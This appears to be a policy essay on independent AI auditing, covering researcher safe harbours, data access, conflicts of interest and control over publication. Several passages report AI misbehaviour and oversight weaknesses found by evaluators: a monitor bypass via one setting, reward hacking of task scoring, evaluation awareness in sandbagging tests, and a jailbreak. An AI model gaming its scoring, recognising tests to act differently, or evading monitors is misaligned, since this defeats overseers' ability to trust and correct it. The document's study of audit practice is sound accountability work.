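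Suspending a researcher's account weakens the evidence from their tests. If a company blocks a researcher after 200 clean answers instead of 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5% instead of 0.3%. Companies are also most likely to block accounts that send alarming requests, so researchers tend to lose access when investigating the most serious harms.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research in the public interest, provided the researcher followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would promise not to close the accounts of people doing such research. The most important condition was that somebody other than the company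 should have a say in deciding what counts as good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision to their "sole discretion", so researchers could not know in advance whether the promise applied to them.

Companies fairly object that a criminal who wants instructions for a cyberattack can claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register beforehand and report flaws privately first would reduce this danger. It would also alert the company to the investigation, so researchers who need secrecy would still have to work without protection.

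Security researchers already have some legal protection, but it was written for a narrower range of work than AI auditing. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing law covers tests of software security but needs to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs. Someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing a password may therefore have more legal protection than someone who shows that it insults a minority. Deb Raji, who studies and conducts AI audits, added that auditors lack protection against retaliation. Geiger also said that real examples of abandoned research would help persuade lawmakers, which suggests that there was still little evidence of how much research these risks prevent.

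Lawmakers and companies have been slow to act. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their platforms, which an exemption would not change. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers and developers introduce safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, so that victims of careless testing would still have a remedy.

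### Researcher access under EU law

Social media researchers lost much of their data when companies stopped sharing it. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that demand for independent evidence has grown while the supply of data has shrunk, so it is unclear who could check, for example, whether a platform's time limits for teenagers work.

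Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data, so they depend less on platforms' goodwill. It applies to "very large" platforms and search engines, with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for data that is already public, or apply to a national regulator for vetting and then request non-public data. To pass vetting, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or to children. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data, or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

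The detailed rules for non-public data, known as the delegated act, took effect in October 2025 but did not define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that platforms use this gap to interpret the word narrowly, as anonymised totals and datasets they have defined in advance. These may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how many teenagers saw a certain kind of video, but not for one who wants to read the sequence of recommendations a single teenager received.

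Enforcement has also been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission did not accept X's plan to fix this until July 2026, and it gave the company six more months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027, nearly four years after the free interface closed. Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution, which seems fair so far, in a September 2026 lecture summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

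AI came under the Digital Services Act only recently. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It chose that category because ChatGPT can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services, which may lead to disputes about how much of the product Article 40 covers. A newly listed service has four months to comply, so there is practically no experience yet of using Article 40 to study a chatbot.

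Even if the right works well, it will not replace an audit. It does not let researchers test unreleased models, interview staff or inspect a developer's internal agents. It places no duties on a developer without a listed service, or on the vendor of the ranking software. The rule on commercial interests bars commercial audit firms from using it. Courts and regulators can compel more, but they act for their own purposes and not at a researcher's request.

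### Ways to give access safely

Other fields let outsiders examine confidential material without removing it. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and may not copy it. AI companies have begun to use similar arrangements, but in each of them the auditor still has to take something on trust.

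In an *on-site review*, auditors work in the company's offices, on its equipment and under a confidentiality agreement. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice this. By October, Anthropic had promised a METR team "employee-like access", saying that evaluators could examine information too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

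Auditors on site may overhear things the company did not intend to share. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping auditors away from unrelated work and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, an auditor could in some respects be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. They also expect on-site auditors to notice omissions more easily, because these auditors can compare what they are told with what they see. But the auditors still have to trust that nothing important lies outside the area they are allowed to enter.

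How much auditors are allowed to see varies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many of them thought the company's November pilot fell far short of this. One participant, the non-profit Transluce, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests of its models' alignment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six Apollo staff at OpenAI, with defined limits on what they may see. Apollo secured the right to explain those limits publicly. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for such disclosure from all embedded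 evaluators. Disclosure lets readers work out which conclusions an auditor had too little access to reach, though it does not widen that access.

*Secure remote access* is cheaper. The company gives the auditor a monitored laptop, or an online environment in which the auditor can run tests but cannot copy the model. Brundage and colleagues say the environment should also stop the company from watching the tests, since a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them. The auditor has to trust that nobody is watching and that the model in the environment is the one people use. The second assumption is especially doubtful for a developer's internal systems, because they change constantly and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a copy is up to date.

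A company can also share its most sensitive material with only part of the audit team. Firms negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read a competitor's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. In an AI audit, two people might read the training records and tell their colleagues whether these support the developer's claims. The other auditors and everyone who reads the report then have to trust those two people. If the company divides the material among several teams, nobody sees all of it. One team might confirm that the monitors check every action in the logs, while another learns that some agents can act without leaving a log entry. Neither team would see a serious problem unless they shared their findings, which the arrangement may forbid.

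The most technical remedy is *software that lets auditors analyze data without seeing it*. The auditor writes a query, the company approves it, the software runs it where the data is stored, and the auditor receives only the result. The query can run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The enclave also issues a cryptographic record of which program ran. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft, a tool from the non-profit OpenMined, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

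The software has to limit what its answers reveal. Otherwise an auditor could ask how many applicants over 60 the vendor's system rejected, repeat the question with one person left out, and learn that person's result from the difference. Adding a little random error to each answer prevents this. The error hardly matters in a group of 5,000 but could hide a real disparity in a group of 20.

A larger weakness is that the software can only use the data it receives. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for jobs, and that a simple filter rejects some of them before the ranking software scores the rest. The vendor loads only the applications that were scored:

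| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rejected by the filter | 500 | 1,500 |
| Scored by the software | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Passed | 2,250 | 1,750 |
| Pass rate among those scored | 50% | 50% |
| Pass rate among all applicants | 45% | 35% |

The auditor asks for the pass rates and receives 50% for both sexes. The enclave proves that it ran the right program, and the arithmetic is correct. But the auditor would still miss a gap of ten percentage points, because the cryptographic record does not show that 2,000 people are missing from the data.

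Auditors need another way to check that the evidence is complete. Brundage and colleagues suggest randomly sampling the company's logs, comparing its private documents with its public ones, accounting for how it used its computing power, and giving employees a protected way to report what the auditor was not shown. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they recommend that the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

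## Who appoints and pays the auditor

In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Under this *auditee-pays model*, an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to please it. Auditors can usually do so without lying, because most audits involve choices that an honest person could make either way.

### How a conflict of interest changes a finding

Suppose the consultancy testing the vendor's ranking software submits 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and the software passes 40% of the men and 36% of the women. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a four-point gap, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from two points in women's favour to ten points in men's. The consultancy could truthfully write either that it found no statistically significant difference between the sexes, or that women passed less often and it could not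 rule out a gap of ten points. If the vendor has hinted at $200,000 of further work, and the second statement would cut the chance of getting it from 80% to 40%, writing that statement costs the consultancy an average of $80,000 in revenue. Its staff may sincerely come to believe that the first statement is more professional.

Self-interest of this kind is one of five threats to independence in the accountancy profession's international code of ethics. The others are self-review, familiarity, advocacy and intimidation, and AI auditors face all of them.

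*Self-review* means judging work that one helped produce. METR prototyped a way for developers to strengthen their safeguards as their models became more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. If METR assessed whether such a policy was adequate, it would partly be judging its own work.

*Familiarity* makes it socially awkward for auditors to criticise a company. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks come to see its employees almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

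*Advocacy* usually means an auditor has promoted a client's position, for example by lobbying for a bill the client wants. It can also bias an auditor against a company, since someone who has publicly warned that AI is dangerous may be uncomfortable reporting that a system is fairly safe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

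Brundage and colleagues point out that the fear of losing access can be enough for *intimidation*, even without an explicit threat. METR described something similar after studying AI agents inside four companies. It wrote that its work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected its decisions. It seldom contested redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and says the omissions mattered little. But METR itself decided which claims were relevant, and it had a reason to favour the companies even though none of them paid it.

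Accountants also distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if none of these pressures affects their judgement, and independence in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would have no reason to doubt it. Readers of an audit cannot observe the auditor's mind, so they have to rely largely on appearances. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, accordingly defines a conflict of interest for its staff as an "actual or perceived" conflict between private interests and official duties.

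The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how an auditor can be independent without appearing so. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended, so the investigator had no family tie to the board during the work. Some readers will doubt the findings anyway. An auditor with no visible ties to a company may instead privately hope for a job there, which is harder to notice.

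### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different terms make auditors more honest comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied plants covered by this rule in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to audit it. The firm measured pollutants on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator.

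The rules already included several safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

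Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the reforms and left the other 240 under the old rules. They assigned an auditor at random to each reformed plant, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

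Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare what auditors reported with what independent technicians found. These approximate figures, calculated from their estimates, cover all the main pollutants:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
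| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to invent readings just below the limit to avoid attention. For particles in smoke, they reported that 73% of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but re-checks found only 19% in that range. At the reformed plants, auditors reported 39% in that range and re-checks found 14%, so some auditors were probably still making up numbers.

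Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

Factories also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the fall in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but often not enough to comply.

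Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit. An honest report would therefore cost a very dirty plant much more than one slightly over the limit. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules also increase the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

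The researchers put the cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also note that two years may have been too short for the people doing the re-checks to start colluding with the auditors.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment shows that the reforms worked as a package, but not how much each one contributed, because every reformed plant received all of them. The sample was too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore does not establish that a central fund alone would have made auditors honest.

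The parts probably depended on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win business even with the checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still be tempted to skip the measurements.

There is some separate evidence for two parts of the reform, the accuracy bonuses and the re-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began in the second year. This suggests that the bonuses mattered, but they began everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Auditors also seemed to become more accurate at ordinary plants after someone had recently re-checked one of their clients, though Duflo and colleagues consider this evidence tentative.

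Evidence from elsewhere suggests that paying people more does little if nobody checks their work. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. An auditor in Gujarat could likewise have taken the larger fee without doing better work.

Credit ratings provide evidence on how the source of payment affects judgments. Most rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate, but some charge investors. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated company had more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influenced its ratings. But Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team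 judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same employer, so the source of an organisation's income does not fully determine how biased each of its employees will be. This supports separating the people who write audit findings from those who sell audits.

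The most useful result from Gujarat for AI may be that the same firms behaved differently under different rules. Changing auditors' working terms might therefore achieve more than accrediting reputable auditors. But three differences between Gujarat and AI auditing limit the comparison.

Pollution readings are unusually easy to check because a second team can measure the same chemical at the same pipe. A second team could likewise repeat 1,000 queries to a chatbot and compare the failure rates, but it cannot re-measure a judgement that a developer's safeguards are adequate. Paying auditors to agree with a second opinion on such a judgement might only teach them to predict that opinion. Bazerman and other researchers have argued that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The problem in Gujarat was mostly that auditors made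 up numbers, so the experiment there is weaker evidence about a diligent auditor with an unconscious bias.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. If the six companies that signed the White House agreement each had one audit a year, re-checking 20% of the audits would mean about one re-check a year. Random assignment would also achieve less with so few companies, because each qualified auditor would soon be assigned to a company it had already audited.

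The most important difference may be that Gujarat's regulator could close a factory, and the plants that cut their pollution were those most likely to face its harshest penalties. Under a voluntary agreement, a damning audit might bring an AI company little more than bad publicity. Around 30% of the Gujarat plants submitted no audit in a given year, though the law required one, and the reforms did not clearly change that. A company with no such legal duty can withdraw from auditing more easily.

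### How AI evaluators are funded

AI assessors generally depend on a mix of payments from AI companies and philanthropy, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR and Apollo Research have reached opposite conclusions about which to accept.

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, previously wrote that it was open to donations from such employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

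METR does accept free use of the companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating them. If a long task for an AI agent costs $10 to run, 100,000 free tasks are worth $1 million, and the company can stop providing them. Free use for the auditor's other research is more like a gift than free use for testing the company's own model, which is hard to object to because the auditor needs access to that model anyway.

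Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, until the field has developed better arrangements. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A contractual fee is easier to identify than a series of favours. But even if the fee is fixed, a company that dislikes one report can hire a different evaluator for the next.

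Governments provide some of the money. The UK's AI Security Institute is among METR's donors, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Government funding reduces an evaluator's dependence on companies, but a government that wants to promote or regulate its AI industry may also prefer certain findings.

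Large donors can create a similar dependence. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants in 2026 from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. The grants total about $26 million, of which $22.7 million arrived in October. An organisation that relies on one donor for this much money may hesitate to publish something the donor would dislike. Publishing the amounts lets readers judge this risk, but it does not make the organisation less dependent on the donor.

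Auditors' staff may have financial interests of their own. Many people with the right skills come from AI companies, and Tech Policy Press notes that they often hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. This rule is sensible, but it can exclude the people who know the company best. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

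People also move between companies and auditors. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of these companies are well suited to evaluating their models. Moves from auditor to company are at least as worrying, because auditors who hope to work for a company have a reason to please it. Pay at the companies has risen rapidly, which makes these jobs more tempting and, Barnes said, made it harder for METR to recruit.

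### Alternatives to the auditee-pays model

Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend a payment model for AI audits because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. Each of the main options reduces a different source of bias:

| Arrangement | Bias it reduces | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that selects and pays auditors | Hope of being rehired by the company | Contributors may influence the fund or leave it |
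| Compulsory levy on companies | Fear that a company will withhold money | Needs a law or a binding agreement |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies' search for a lenient auditor | Needs an expert regulator free of political pressure |
| Payment by insurers | Leniency about losses the insurer would cover | Gives little reason to study uninsured harms |
| Payment by customers | Leniency towards the seller | Customers who pay nothing also benefit |
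| Fees not tied to results | Reward for a favourable conclusion | Leaves the hope of future work |
| Rotation of auditors | Familiarity and reliance on one client | New auditors have to learn the systems again |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Hope of a job, or loyalty to an old employer | Shrinks an already small pool of experts |
| Ban on selling other services | Self-review and fear of losing larger contracts | Costs auditors income and companies advice |

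A 2025 proposal published by Tech Policy Press gives the most detailed description of the pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the proposal estimates at $10 million to $50 million a year. If a demanding audit costs about $1 million, even $10 million would pay for ten audits a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. But the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would recruit the founding members and provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, the non-profit might also hesitate to assign an auditor whom its largest contributor dislikes.

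A levy would deal with that last problem because companies could not refuse to pay, but it would not settle who chooses the auditors. If an industry body administered the levy, the companies could still favour lenient auditors as a group, even if no company could choose its own auditor.

Insurers have a direct interest in accuracy because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The German inspection associations known as TÜV began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. This arrangement suits accidents of limited size, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million would bear only 1% of a $50 billion disaster, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough study of whether one could happen. Insurers also have no direct interest in harms for which nobody is liable, which is why the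 Tech Policy Press proposal calls for stronger liability laws.

Customers' interests may differ from those of the people a system affects. An employer that buys the ranking software wants to know whether the software picks good staff, but may be less eager to pay for evidence that it discriminates.

Auditors can reduce some conflicts of interest without new institutions. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit-rating agencies that required payment up front for their ratings. An auditor paid in advance loses no money on the current job by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. But as with Apollo Research's fixed fees, the client can still hire a different auditor next time.

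Rotation reduces an auditor's hope of repeat business, but it is not enough by itself. The Gujarat plants' auditors filed false reports despite the three-year limit. Rotation also wastes time when a system takes long to understand. If an auditor needs three months to learn how a developer's systems work, learning takes up a quarter of a one-year term but only about 8% of a three-year term. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest that periods of more than one year may be preferable in complex settings.

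Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. These would make audits harder to staff at first. In January 2026, probably only a few hundred specialised evaluators worked full-time on frontier AI, so barring even 20 of them from an audit could delay it. A shorter ban that covers only the companies a person has audited or worked for would reduce the available staff less than a general ban.

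The best-known example cited for banning auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit is the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. US law now restricts which services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. In AI, the few organisations best able to find a weakness may also be the best able to advise on fixing it, so a strict ban would have greater drawbacks. Under a ban, an auditor could still describe the weakness in its report, and the company could hire someone else to design the fix.

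Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. The developers would have no audit fee to lose, but each could gain from a harsh finding about a rival, or they could agree to be lenient with each other. Curi reports that some people think such reviews are unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

Combining several of these measures would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. A fund could assign an auditor from an approved list, set the fee in advance, and pay a second team to repeat a random part of the tests. On a $1 million audit, repeating a fifth of the work might add about $200,000. Brundage and colleagues separately recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for checks on the quality of audits, and that a new body be able to revoke auditors' accreditation.

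Auditors would still depend on companies for access, so even an auditor with a secure income would have a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

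## Who controls the questions, the wording and the publication

An auditor's contract usually covers more than access and the fee. It can also specify which system the auditor tests, how long the testing lasts, what standard applies, and who must approve the report before anyone else reads it. A company can use each of these terms to change what readers learn.

### Before the testing starts

The company first decides whether to have an audit at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that promises outside tests of safeguards only if the developer judges that "a deployment warrants" them. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission such one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings.

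The contract then has to define the system, which is harder than naming a model because AI agents work through surrounding software, often called a harness, that gives them tools and tracks their progress. The computing budget also affects the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of simulated cyberattacks by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A contract that limited the test to 10 million tokens would have produced a score that was accurate for that budget but understated what a well-funded attacker could do. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound.

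OpenAI also asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. A company specifying part of the method is normally a reason for caution, but this request would tend to make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than a stripped-down test would.

A company may also supply the questions. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, it used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided and found a single jailbreak that worked across them. If it had found none, readers could not have known whether OpenAI had chosen requests it knew its safeguards would block.

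An auditor who writes the questions may still have little control if somebody else scores the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's framework, including its metrics and scoring, from authority over its content. In 2025, several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the UK led the testing and analysis. Kenya did not set the scoring, and the automated judges were least reliable in Kiswahili. Similarly, a software vendor can control the verdict of an audit if a consultancy writes 1,000 test applications for the vendor's ranking software but the vendor decides how large a gap counts as discrimination.

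Scoring rules can greatly change a result. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, and excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. METR had a good reason for the lower figure, but anyone free to choose a rule after seeing both numbers could have roughly doubled or halved the result. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

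A developer that knows the date of a review can select convenient documents and remind staff to follow procedures. Charnock and colleagues suggest random spot checks within an agreed period, similar to unannounced inspections of nuclear sites and food businesses. These would be difficult at AI companies, which need time to vet visitors and set up secure access. A contract can instead require a new review after a serious incident or a change in monitoring, but often only the developer will know that this has happened.

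### Between the draft and the reader

At first, outside evaluators of the leading models had almost no control over publication. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Terms now vary more. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about their arrangements, the possible answers ranged from letting evaluators publish without the company's approval after the model's release to having the company review the report and publish it itself.

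OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from its contracts with assessors, which outsiders seldom see. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. However, the approval clause, as printed, does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds. The extracts also define the assessor's work product and the terms of the contract as confidential, so an assessor who objected to a change might need OpenAI's permission to say so.

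Another extract exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version of a model from confidentiality. Under that term, if OpenAI refused to approve a researcher's pre-release findings, the researcher could perhaps repeat the tests after launch, but the results would come too late to influence the decision to launch.

METR obtained better terms for its study of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026. None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Each company could also withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the release of its information, so readers cannot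 tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

OpenAI kept more power over the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research could publish an agreed description of the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their report did discuss the significance of the redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings simply because they were unfavourable. The last condition is essential because a damaging finding is nearly always commercially sensitive.

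Many readers will see only a summary, and the company often writes it. OpenAI, for example, summarises outside assessments in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. Even an accurate summary can mislead by leaving out one sentence. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI's guidance gives both results and treats the second as a reason for caution about the first.

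### Why selective publication destroys assurance

Suppose a company commissions audits of ten products and publishes only the eight favourable reports. Each published report accurately shows that one product passed, but a reader who does not know that the company withholds unfavourable reports sees a perfect record. Readers cannot judge how careful the company is from the fact that every published report is favourable, because that would be true even if only two products had passed.

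The damage is greater when all the audits examine the same product. Suppose an audit of the ranking software gives a favourable result 95% of the time if the software is fair and 20% of the time if it discriminates, and a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the vendor commissions one audit and publishes it whatever the result, a favourable report raises the probability that the software is fair to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

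Now suppose the vendor commissions several audits, each with its own independent chance of error, and publishes one favourable report without mentioning the others. Discriminatory software has a probability of 1 − 0.8^n of passing at least one of n audits:

| Audits commissioned | Chance that discriminatory software passes at least one | Chance that the software is fair, given a favourable report |
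|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

With ten audits, the favourable report should raise a reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%. A reader who assumes there was just one audit will still raise it to 83%. The auditor who wrote the published report may be honest and unaware of the other nine. A vendor gains a similar advantage by trying ten metrics within one audit and reporting the best, though the advantage is smaller if the metrics tend to agree.

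Readers could correct for this if they knew how many audits had begun, but they rarely do. METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy under which only the researchers directly involved know which developer's non-public model they are studying, and they discuss it by codename. The policy rightly protects companies' unreleased products, but it also means that an evaluation a company abandons halfway may leave no public trace.

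Some testing schemes have explicitly allowed selective disclosure. When Scale AI announced an agreement to test models for the US AI Safety Institute, it told developers they could choose whether to share their results with the institute. This may have attracted developers who would otherwise have avoided outside tests, but it also let them keep their worst results private. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different approach with a new testing programme. It will publish the results online (ANSI, 2026), and it keeps the test data out of models' training sets. Developers can still decline to enter, but if NIST publishes every result, they have to decide before they know their scores.

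### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have started to set minimum terms of their own. In late 2025 several of them launched the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its notice for the launch event in San Diego. The speakers included staff from Transluce, METR, the biological risk organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The first version of the standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is dated 4 December 2025.

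AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues describe it, sets conditions for an individual evaluation in four areas: access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. Evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and ideally have access to its internals. They need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests. Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator controls the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. OpenAI's approval clause, as written, is hard to reconcile with analytic autonomy unless OpenAI uses it only to correct facts and protect secrets.

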